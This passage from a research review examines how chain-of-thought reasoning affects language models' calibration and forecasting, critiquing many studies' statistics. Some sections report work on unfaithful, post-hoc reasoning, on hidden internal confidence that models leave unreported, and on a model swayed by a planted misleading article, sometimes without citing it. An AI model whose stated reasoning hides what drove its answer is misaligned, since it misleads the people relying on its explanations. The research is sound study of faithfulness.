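A programming error could be responsible, though this is only a guess. If the top bin ran from 0.9 to just below 1, the calculation would leave out every answer given with a confidence of exactly 1. That would remove many of the worst cases, since all eleven of the confident mistakes that Hiremath and Hiremath list had a confidence of 1. The gap is simpler to calculate and probably more trustworthy.

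The gap between confidence and accuracy supports nearly the opposite of the paper's argument. Overconfidence was largest without reasoning and about half as large with heavy reasoning, because accuracy rose by 28 percentage points while confidence, already near its maximum, rose by only 3. The claim that light reasoning produces the worst calibration depends entirely on the ECE figures.

Hiremath and Hiremath explain their results with a "lock-in" account, in which a language model picks an answer at the start and then only adds support for it. The strict form of this account doesn't fit such a large rise in accuracy, because it implies that reasoning can never correct a wrong answer. They acknowledge that real models can change their answers.

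Even the gap is weak evidence, since only 574 of 1,368 replies were usable. The model may hedge more often instead of giving a number when it is uncertain, and leaving those replies out would make it look more confident than it is. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, answered only without reasoning, so its results can't show whether the pattern holds beyond the small model.

### Questions on which people disagree

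People can also disagree about a question because it is ambiguous. If 60 out of 100 people think that a statement follows from a text, an estimate of 60% describes their opinion well. A model's estimate of 98% would match the majority answer but fail to reflect the disagreement.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI, a collection of more than 4,600 such items with 100 human answers each. In two of its three question sets, people judged whether a statement was true, false or undetermined given a short text. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. The researchers compared the spread of the models' preferences, before and after reasoning, with the spread of human answers.

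Reasoning brought the models closer to the spread of human answers in 19 of 21 cases. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the most common human answer, rose for every model on two of the question sets but fell for five of the seven models on the third.

Chen and colleagues gave each of the seven models the chains written by all seven, to find out whether the reasoning text or the model reading it was responsible. The choice of chain explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy, so different models reading the same chain did almost equally well. But the model reading the chain explained 83%, 68% and 77% of the variation in how far the model's preferences were from the human spread on the three sets. The researchers conclude that a long chain determines which answer the model ranks first but has little influence on how it divides the rest of its preference.

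The chain influenced the top answer mostly near its end. On one set, the choice of chain explained 38% of the variation in accuracy when the models had read the first 80% of the chain, 65% when they had read 90%, and 99.5% when they had read all of it. The last part of a chain usually states the conclusion, so this fits the earlier evidence that models copy an answer from their reasoning.

The findings about spread are less secure because of how Chen and colleagues calculated it. A network first gives each option a raw score $s_j$, and the standard way to turn these into probabilities is

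$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Chen and colleagues instead divided each score by the sum of the scores. Suppose that three options score 20, 18 and 16. The standard formula gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while simple division gives 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the model's behaviour, but division would then give 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The measured spread therefore depends partly on the general level of a model's scores, which may differ between models for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. This could partly explain why the choice of model seemed to matter so much.

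It also casts doubt on the finding that reasoning brought models closer to people. Müller and colleagues gave multiple-choice exams to models from the same family as OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the seven models, and found that after reasoning they put nearly all their probability on one letter. With standard probabilities, reasoning might well have moved gpt-oss further from human opinion when people were divided. The result about the top answer is less doubtful because division normally doesn't change the order of the options.

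Asking models to state a percentage avoids this problem. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, had models predict what share of people would call a post hateful, see a given emotion in it or prefer one chatbot reply to another. On items where at least a third of people disagreed with the majority, prompting ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the average error on chatbot replies fell from 27 to 20 percentage points.

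Models trained to reason did worse on these divided items, beating their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Longer thinking rarely produced a significant improvement. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the replies and found that the reasoning models usually concentrated on the official labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the ordinary models paid more attention to differences between people. This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are better calibrated about their own answers, because a model can judge well whether it has found the majority view without knowing how large the majority is.

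Ni and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from training that rewards a single correct answer, not from the reasoning itself. The improvement in ordinary models supports this, but the reasoning models also differ from their counterparts in other ways. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) compares the same models with thinking on and off, in a task where they imitated individual survey respondents. Thinking changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, but it brought the variation in answers closer to that of real people. The effect was clearest for Gemma 4, whose variance rose from 83% of the human figure to 93%.

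Reasoning models still tend to avoid the middle of the scale. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people and eight reasoning models how likely one everyday event was, given another, such as worse traffic than usual after an accident on the highway. The models mostly agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely, but they seldom gave a number near the middle, even where people's typical answer was close to 50. The researchers didn't test the same models without reasoning, so the cause could be the reasoning or how developers trained the models.

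## Forecasts of real events with and without reasoning prompts

Asking a model to reason step by step also moves its forecasts of real events away from 50%, as Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) found with four ordinary models in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. The forecasts became slightly more accurate, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

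The researchers compared 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, using 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench. All the outcomes became known in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. One question was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of 2024. Another was whether the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport in France would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December. The prompts supplied no news articles, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

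The control prompt asked for a probability from 0% to 100% in the format "Forecast: X%". The step-by-step prompt also told the model to explain its reasoning at each stage. But the control prompt didn't forbid reasoning, so some control forecasts may be reasoned estimates, like many of the "direct" mathematics answers that Ariel and colleagues collected. If so, the experiment understates the effect of reasoning.

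### More extreme forecasts

With the control prompt, forecasts were an average of 13.4 percentage points from 50%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 17.2 points. A prompt for "Bayesian reasoning", which told the model to start from a prior probability and update it with each new piece of information, raised it to 19.9.

Of the 37 alternative prompts, 34 also made forecasts more extreme to some degree, so reasoning isn't the only cause. Telling the model that it was a highly accurate "superforecaster" moved forecasts to 17.1 points away from 50%, almost as far as step-by-step reasoning did. Offering a $100 tip for a correct forecast of 0% or 100%, and nothing for a forecast of 50%, moved them to only 16.0 points away. A warning against overconfidence left them at 13.7 points.

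The effect of reasoning also depends on the kind of reasoning. Forecasts stayed at 13.9 points when the model wrote a dialogue between someone who expected the event and someone who didn't. This fits the distinction between exploring and justifying chains, although the dialogue didn't make forecasts more accurate. But forecasts moved to 17.5 points when a prompt told the model to propose five answers, evaluate them and select the best. This result doesn't fit the distinction, because the model explores alternatives under that prompt too.

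In the main analysis, step-by-step reasoning lowered the Brier score by 0.011, while the Bayesian prompt raised it by 0.030 and the five-answer prompt by 0.033. Only the two increases were statistically significant after a correction for the number of prompts tested. The paper seems to apply this correction twice. The p-value for step-by-step reasoning is about 0.04 before correction and 0.25 after one correction, but the paper lists 0.25 as the uncorrected value and 0.77 as the corrected one. The conclusion doesn't change, because 0.25 isn't significant either.

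### When extreme forecasts score better

A more extreme forecast can score worse, as the question about the temperature in Clermont-Ferrand shows. Whether one December day will be warmer than another a week earlier is close to a coin flip, so if reasoning moves the forecast from 50% to 60%, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.26. On the Crimea question, by contrast, moving from 10% to 3% would have improved the score from 0.01 to about 0.001.

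For a group of similar forecasts, a more extreme probability helps if it is closer to the true frequency than the old one. Moving from 60% to 70% improves the expected score only if the events happen more than 65% of the time.

The same idea can be applied to a whole set of forecasts. Let $d$ be the distance of a forecast from 0.5, counted as positive if the forecast was on the right side and negative if it was on the wrong side. A forecast of 0.75 has $d = 0.25$ if the event happens and $d = -0.25$ if it doesn't. The squared error is $(0.5-d)^2$, so the average over all forecasts is

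$$\text{Brier} = 0.25 - \overline{d} + \overline{d^2}$$

The middle term rewards forecasts for being on the right side, and the last term is a penalty that grows with extremeness, whether or not the forecasts are right. More extreme forecasts therefore score better only if $\overline{d}$ rises by more than $\overline{d^2}$ does.

The published means and standard deviations of the forecasts are enough to calculate the penalty. The penalty and the change in Brier score then give the change in $\overline{d}$, which is how far a prompt moved forecasts toward what happened. The table uses the plain average changes in Brier score, which are about 0.005 lower than the main analysis's estimates.

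| Prompt | Average distance from 50% (points) | Change in Brier score | Average movement toward the outcome (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 | – | – |
| "Out of 100 similar cases" | 15.2 | −0.019 | 2.9 |
| Base rate first | 15.9 | −0.016 | 2.8 |
| Step by step | 17.2 | −0.016 | 3.3 |
| Five candidate answers | 17.5 | +0.028 | −1.3 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.025 | 0.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning made forecasts 3.8 points more extreme and moved them 3.3 points toward the outcome. The Bayesian prompt made them 6.5 points more extreme but brought them little closer to the outcome overall, because movements toward and away from it almost cancelled out.

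Step-by-step reasoning seems to have done more than scale up the control forecasts' distances from 50%. The control's Brier score works out to about 0.22. Multiplying those distances by 1.28, which would make the control forecasts as extreme as the step-by-step ones, would have worsened that score by about 0.005. Even if step-by-step reasoning truly left the Brier score unchanged, the forecasts must have moved 1.7 points toward the outcomes to offset the penalty for being more extreme. In that case, reasoning made the forecasts more informative but also too extreme, as in the earlier example of ten events.

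### Base rates, updating and invented conditions

Two of the most helpful prompts asked about base rates. One asked how many of 100 similar cases would end in the event, and the other asked for the historical frequency of similar events before considering the details of the case. Their benefits were statistically significant only in a simpler analysis, which overstated the certainty of the results by treating about 390 comparisons as independent, although they came from four models answering the same 100 questions.

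These prompts may also have helped by lowering the forecasts. The average forecast was 45.3% with the control prompt and about 43% with either base-rate prompt. If 35% of the events happened, lowering every control forecast by 2.6 points, the average reduction with the "100 similar cases" prompt, would improve the Brier score by about 0.005. That is a quarter of that prompt's benefit, without any better judgment about individual events. In a second study, combining the two prompts lowered the average forecast further, to 38.4%, but improved the Brier score by only 0.004.

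*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses from Metaculus, which runs tournaments for forecasting bots, gives some support for using base rates. In a survey of bot makers from autumn 2025, among the prizewinners, 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. The survey can't show whether this caused their success, because careful bot makers probably do other things well too. The synthesis also reports that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse in two further experiments, though the samples were small.

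It may seem odd that Bayesian reasoning should hurt, since it is the standard way to revise a probability. One possible reason is that models count the same evidence more than once. In terms of odds, the rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times L_3$$

where each $L$ is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing, or odds of 1 to 4, and the model lists three encouraging signs that each double the odds. The new odds are 8 to 4, which is a 67% chance. But if all three signs come from the same announcement by a party leader, only one doubling is justified, and the chance is 33%.

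This explanation is a guess, but double counting would make forecasts more extreme without making them more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may imitate the form of Bayesian updating without being able to do the probabilistic reasoning it requires.

The second study included a prompt by experienced human forecasters that did similar damage, worsening the Brier score by 0.023. It has the model give the odds of the event, think of two or three related statements, and give new odds on the assumption that each of those is true. The model then has to combine everything into a final forecast. For one statement $B$, the correct way to do so is

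$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)$$

The prompt doesn't ask for the probability of $B$ or how likely the event is if $B$ is false, so the model lacks most of the terms in the formula. For example, a model might give an event a 20% chance, then estimate a 60% chance if a rival company went bankrupt. If it settles on 40% as a compromise, it may be greatly overestimating the chance of bankruptcy. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, while the six models' averages over all the prompts were between 41.5% and 44.8%. People also tend to consider an event more likely after imagining that it has happened, as in Carroll's experiment on the 1976 election.

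### Prompts for models that already reason

The second study used the same 100 questions and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini to the original four. It tested 18 new prompts, including combinations of the better prompts from the first study, prompts written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools, and prompts from earlier research. None of the new prompts significantly improved on the control, and the reasoning models' results were similar to those of the other models.

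This isn't surprising for o1 and o1-mini, because they reason before answering even with the control prompt. For these models, the experiment compares two kinds of reasoned estimates.

Models trained to reason had no obvious advantage either. Averaged over all the prompts, o1 had a Brier score of 0.216 and o1-mini 0.217, compared with 0.208 for GPT-4o and 0.207 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in scores to reasoning. Long reasoning may add little when the model has no recent information to reason about.

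The 18 prompts also included the ForecastBench scratchpad and what seems to be ForecastBench's direct prompt. Compared with the control, the scratchpad worsened the Brier score by 0.003 and the direct prompt by 0.006. The 0.003 gap between the two prompts could easily be due to chance. It is also an average that includes the two reasoning models, which don't give a direct estimate under either prompt.

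In *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Halldórsson (2026) had six models forecast the outcomes of 53 markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The models made forecasts almost every day from late July to mid-September 2025 and received summaries of recent news about each market. One prompt asked directly for a probability, and the other asked for intermediate reasoning steps first.

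This produced 6,810 pairs of forecasts, each pair made by the same model for the same market on the same day. The median difference in Brier score between the two prompts was zero, overall and for each of the six models. On average, four models did very slightly better with the reasoning prompt, while the two versions of Google's Gemma 3 did very slightly better without it.

A median difference of exactly zero is weak evidence that reasoning makes no difference. Suppose a model gives the same number with both prompts 60% of the time, does better with reasoning 30% of the time and does worse 10% of the time. The median difference is zero, even though reasoning helps three times as often as it hurts. A statistical test found a difference between the prompts ($p < 0.001$), which Halldórsson attributes to the large number of pairs. But the number of pairs overstates the amount of independent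 data, because there were only 53 outcomes and forecasts for the same market on successive days are closely related.

A more serious problem is that the two prompts may not have changed whether the models reasoned. The thesis describes instructions to output only a single probability, which conflict with a request to write reasoning steps first. If most models obeyed the stricter instruction, both of their forecasts were direct estimates. DeepSeek-R1 writes a chain of thought with either prompt, so both of its forecasts were reasoned. In both cases, we would expect little difference between the prompts.

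DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate of the six models and did better than DeepSeek's chat model V3, which is about the same size. This is consistent with a benefit from reasoning, although the two models' training differed. All six were less accurate than the market prices.

### Live tournaments in 2026

AI forecasters have improved much since these experiments. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by only 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance ($p = 0.935$). Their lead was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

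The best individual people still have a slight edge over the best bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Choosing good bots for a team also matters, because a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind the professionals.

Other comparisons also suggest that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison depends on extrapolation, because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024. De Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer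 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. He works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing systems. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second in the cup.

It is hard to tell how much of this progress comes from reasoning, because nobody enters the same system with and without it. The leading system on ForecastBench, by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on them and has several models make forecasts. Another model then analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast. Sarfati and colleagues run a cleaner test, taking a single model's forecast before and after it reasons.

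Comparing models' leaderboard ranks can be misleading. In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench was GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that it did so well partly because the questions taken from prediction markets came with the market's forecast. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. o3, a reasoning model, led on questions generated from data such as economic statistics. ForecastBench used both direct and scratchpad prompts at the time, but the paper doesn't compare their scores.

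Prophet Arena, another live benchmark, also shows models the market prices. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that every model receives the same news and prices and gives a short rationale with its probabilities. The shared inputs make the models easier to compare, but the rationales mean that the forecasts aren't direct estimates.

The most useful evidence on reasoning effort comes from the bots that Metaculus runs itself. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered 65 bots with nearly identical prompts and the same kind of access to news. Two of the models were entered at both high effort and their default setting. The scores below measure how much better a bot did than the other Metaculus bots on the same questions.

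| Model | Effort | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | High | 11.32 | 7.18 to 15.45 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | High | 8.94 | 6.35 to 11.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 8.62 | 5.12 to 12.11 |
| GPT-4.1, optimised prompt | No reasoning mode | 6.84 | 3.10 to 10.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | Default | 6.47 | 3.68 to 9.26 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Default | 6.20 | 2.88 to 9.52 |

High effort raised GPT-5.2's score by about 2 points and Claude's by nearly 3. Both comparisons are between reasoned estimates, because the prompt makes every bot write a rationale before giving a probability. The bot has to describe what would happen if nothing changed, a scenario in which the answer is "no", and a scenario in which it is "yes", so even a bot with little or no hidden reasoning considers both outcomes.

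The differences are also smaller than some that are unrelated to effort. At high effort, GPT-5.1 scored 2.7 points more than its successor, GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1, an older model without a reasoning mode, scored slightly more than GPT-5.2 and Claude at their default settings. It had a specially optimised prompt, but that prompt had done worse than the ordinary one in autumn 2025 (2.76 against 4.71).

The tournament had about 300 questions, too few to settle whether more effort helps. If the errors in the two scores were independent, reliably detecting a difference of 2.4 points would take about 2,000 questions. The actual number is probably lower, because two versions of a model tend to do well or badly on the same questions. Metaculus could reduce the uncertainty by calculating the difference on each question instead of comparing the two averages.

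## What a forecasting model would answer before it reasons

When Sarfati and colleagues made a forecasting model answer without reasoning, it mostly gave the same answers with about the same confidence, and its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that other models' probabilities for a single case depend considerably on which reasoning the model happened to write. The two results are compatible because a model's individual estimates for a question can vary while their average stays the same.

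### The same questions with an empty chain of thought

Sarfati and colleagues tested Eternis-Forecaster 32B, which the company Eternis trained on open-ended forecasting questions. One question asks where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have their first court hearing, and the right answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court.

For each question, the researchers let the model reason freely ten times and forced an immediate answer ten times. Forcing an answer prevents the model from reasoning first and gives steadier results than requesting one. When Ariel and colleagues reworded their request for a final answer, the accuracy of requested answers rose and fell with the amount of reasoning, while the accuracy of forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%.

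| Question set | Questions | News articles in the prompt | Forced answer matches usual reasoned answer | Rank correlation of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 302 | Usually five | 67% | 0.90 |
| Late 2025 | 491 | Usually five | 64% | 0.87 |
| Early 2026 | 330 | Almost none | 56% | 0.78 |

The "usual" answer is the one the model gave most often after reasoning. The last column compares the model's average stated confidence on each question with and without reasoning. A value of 1 would mean that both methods ranked the questions in the same order. Reasoning didn't systematically raise or lower confidence.

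The lower match in early 2026 may be due more to the missing articles than to the date. Without articles, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and its answers may vary more.

The 67% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often reasoned answers agree with each other. The 8-billion-parameter version of the forecaster gave its most common answer in 66% of reasoned runs at the least random setting tested, and in only 30% at the most random. Some forced answers would therefore differ from the usual one even if reasoning only added randomness. Comparing two separate batches of reasoned answers would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

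On about two-thirds of the main test questions, the leading candidate's token probability was higher after the model's own reasoning than after an empty block. As with the exam questions, it may have risen only because the reasoning already contained the answer. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right answer 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

Stated confidence barely moved even though a third of the answers changed. It may mostly reflect how hard the question looks, which is the same with or without a chain of thought.

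Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main test set and by less on the other two. A forced answer may understate what a model could do if trained to answer directly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) includes such a model, based on Qwen3. It was right 63.4% of the time on an outside test set, compared with 67.5% for the best of four versions trained to reason. Two of those four did worse than the direct model.

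There are other reasons for caution about the forced-answer result. It comes from a single model. Two of the paper's six authors work for Eternis, and the other four work for Goodfire, whose AI research platform ran the experiments with human feedback. Because the answers are open-ended, the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would change the probability the model gives to a fixed event.

### Choosing when to reason

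Sarfati and colleagues also used the forced answers to predict when reasoning would be worthwhile. They took the eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and measured how spread out they were using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, 0.69 when two answers share it equally, and 2.08 when all eight do. The table divides the main test questions into thirds by entropy.

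| Spread of forced answers | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

Accuracy rose by 4 points in both the middle and high groups, although the researchers conclude that reasoning helps in the middle group and barely helps in the high one. With about 100 questions in each group, a 4-point gain is roughly four questions, so the differences between groups could easily be chance. The three groups' gains average 3.3 points, and rounding can't explain why the overall gain is only 1.9. Perhaps the two analyses scored forced answers differently.

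The high group may need evidence more than reasoning. Only 5% of its prompts mentioned the right answer, compared with 16% in the low group. The smaller forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions whose articles mentioned the right answer, and on about 30% of the others.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to decide from the forced answers whether the model should reason. It saved 30% to 47% of the tokens and kept accuracy within about 1 point of always reasoning. But reasoning adds only 1.9 points on the main test, so losing 1 point would give up about half of that gain. Never reasoning would also save much more, since a forced answer takes 50 to 70 times less compute. The classifier still did better than choosing at random which questions to reason about.

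### Whether the model has already decided

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that forecasts are "largely fixed before reasoning begins". Getting the same answer with and without reasoning doesn't prove this, because a model could reach that answer in two separate ways, just as someone might guess a sum correctly and then work it out.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, offer a stricter definition. For a yes-or-no question, they track the model's preference throughout its reply:

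$$\delta = \ln \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

The model commits to its eventual answer at the first point where that answer leads by a clear margin and then stays ahead until the model gives it. The main margin is $|\delta| \ge 2$, which means the answer has a probability of at least 88%. Early commitment doesn't by itself show that the written reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

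Stronger evidence comes from intervening inside the network. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could usually predict a chat model's final answer from its *activations* (the numbers a network computes internally) just before it began reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Changing the activations along the direction used for the prediction often flipped the answer, much more often than equal changes in unrelated directions. This suggests that the network's state before reasoning helps cause the answer.

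How early a model settles on an answer depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the forecasting study, forced DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss to answer at successive points in their reasoning. On exam questions that mainly require recall, the forced answers usually matched the final one from the start. On graduate-level science questions, they began near chance and improved gradually.

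Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made Qwen3-4B give an answer after every sentence of its reasoning. The answer changed at some point on an average of 32% of questions across four kinds of task. It changed on about half of the multiple-choice questions, but almost never when the model had to choose a software tool.

Reasoning matters more when there are steps to work out. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that had to move through a grid, collect a key and open a door. In the first tenth of its reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 0.35 to the move it eventually chose, compared with 0.25 for a random guess among four moves. By the final quarter, the average was 0.92. The model's preferred move changed six times on average. When the researchers inserted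 reasoning from a different decision and forced the model to choose a move, its choice followed the inserted text.

Forecasting questions are probably more like recall tasks than navigation tasks. The model can process the articles in its first pass over the prompt, and it can't use a chain of thought to work out the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. This would also explain why reasoning prompts improved accuracy so little on real events.

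A wrong early answer can also survive the reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, the model from which Eternis built its smaller forecaster, by asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is correct because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Even with thinking switched on, it was wrong at least 85% of the time under every prompt. This is only one trick question, though, and nine of the ten correct replies came from thinking mode.

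### Reading confidence from the activations

Sarfati and colleagues also looked for a better measure of confidence inside the network, using *probes*, small classifiers that read activations. The simplest of their probes averages the activations over the text, giving a list of numbers $\bar{x}$, and turns the average into a probability that the answer is correct:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \bar{x} + b)}}$$

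Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit past questions with known answers, and leaves the language model unchanged. The best probe worked on the same principle but also accounted for how the activations vary together.

On the smaller forecaster, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Yet the two measures separated right from wrong answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence.

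The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model has an internal estimate of its uncertainty that it doesn't report. A simpler explanation is that the probe was trained on tens of thousands of past outcomes, while nobody adjusted the stated numbers to fit those outcomes. A rule that replaced 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% would remove much of the error without looking inside the network. The researchers did recalibrate stated confidence in a separate test on mathematics, and for a model trained to state calibrated confidence, this gave a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

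The case for hidden knowledge is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence, and rescaling the stated numbers wouldn't close that gap. The probe kept its advantage on replies whose reasoning had not already included a probability. In a similar check on the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's AUROC advantage was too uncertain to rely on.

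Reasoning added little to what the probes could detect in the forecaster. Probes that read only the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Because every run on a question starts from the same prompt, these probes can distinguish easy questions from hard ones but not good chains of reasoning from bad ones.

### Removing and inventing evidence

If the written reasoning reflects the forecast, removing an article that influenced the forecast should also change the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on 354 questions with the smaller forecaster, removing one article at a time. They averaged the stated probability over three runs with and without the article, and used word overlap and similar measures to check whether the reasoning changed more than it normally does between runs.

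The size of the change in probability was only weakly related to the change in the reasoning text, with a rank correlation of 0.22. Removing an article moved the probability by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than usual.

Some of those 107 cases may be noise. Suppose that the stated probability varies between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 0.066. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard deviation of

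$$0.066 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.054$$

and would exceed 0.05 by chance about 35% of the time, which is the share the researchers observed. The real variation may well be smaller, but a fixed threshold of 0.05 can't separate an influential article from an unlucky set of runs. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since a model can express the same argument in new words or change a crucial fact in a single word.

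The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107 cases. This suggests that some of the hidden influence is real, unless the same random variation affected both numbers. The researchers call the probe a "lie detector", which goes too far, because a chain of thought that leaves out an influence isn't necessarily a lie.

The reasoning revealed the influence of invented evidence much more often. The researchers had Claude Sonnet write one misleading article for each of 489 questions and added it to the prompt. The forecaster followed the article and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, mentioned it but did not follow it on 14.7%, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Its reasoning was therefore a fairly good guide to whether a false article had influenced it, but its tendency to follow false articles is a more serious problem.

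### Branching from different reasoning

Smolin and Wilder asked how much a model's probability depends on the particular reasoning it writes. They used three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf is a werewolf, and whether one condition in a social science experiment produced a higher average result than another.

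Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 were each given 30 cases of each kind of question. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the answer was "yes", without being told to give a number. The researchers then returned to the end of each piece and asked for a probability five times, which gave $30 \times 5 \times 5 = 750$ probabilities per model for each kind of question.

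If the reasoning text made no difference, answers that followed the same text would be no more alike than answers that followed different texts. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder split the variance within each case into a part due to the text and a remainder:

$$\text{share due to text} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{text}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The share of variance explained was typically about 0.5, well above what chance would produce. Sorting 25 unrelated answers into five groups of five would make the groups appear to explain about a sixth of the variance, before any correction for chance.

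The full effect of reasoning could be larger, because the request for a probability also includes an instruction to give reasoning first. Two answers that share the first piece of reasoning can still differ in what the model writes next, and the calculation counts that difference as part of the remainder.

The choice of text can explain half of the variance even when the probabilities are close together. If all 25 estimates for a patient lie between 18% and 22%, that choice may hardly matter to a doctor.

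Smolin and Wilder also checked whether a model's stated probabilities predict what it will do. In their main experiment, they asked for 16 responses about each case, including probabilities, bets and decisions such as whether to screen the patient. They then inferred a single degree of belief from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

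In a repeat of the test, the models first received a particular piece of reasoning. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict responses that followed a different piece about the same case, but responses that followed the same piece generally predicted better. A model's estimate therefore depends partly on the case and partly on the reasoning it happened to write.

### Stable averages and varying runs

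The finding about stable confidence concerns averages over ten runs, while the branching experiment concerns differences between runs. Suppose a model's forced estimates are 20% for one event and 70% for another. After reasoning three separate times, it gives 10%, 20% and 30% for the first event and 60%, 70% and 80% for the second. The average for each event matches the forced estimate exactly, but a single reasoned forecast could be 10 points away from it.

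Eternis's smaller forecaster showed a similar pattern in repeated runs. At higher randomness settings, its answers to the same question varied more, but its average confidence stayed near 50% and its accuracy near 37% over most of the range.

An agent's estimates can vary even more when it searches for its own evidence. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), one agent estimated in five separate runs the chance that the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The estimates averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In one run, the agent ended at 28% after finding that the site uses fixed map images. The site didn't make the change in time. The agent had found different evidence across the runs, so the spread can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

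Differences between the models may matter too. Eternis trained its model to forecast, which can directly shape the confidence it states, perhaps making that confidence less sensitive to the details of a particular chain of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder used general-purpose models and didn't force an answer before the reasoning, so reasoning may have shifted those models' estimates on average as well as spreading them out.

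## Training a model to state a calibrated probability

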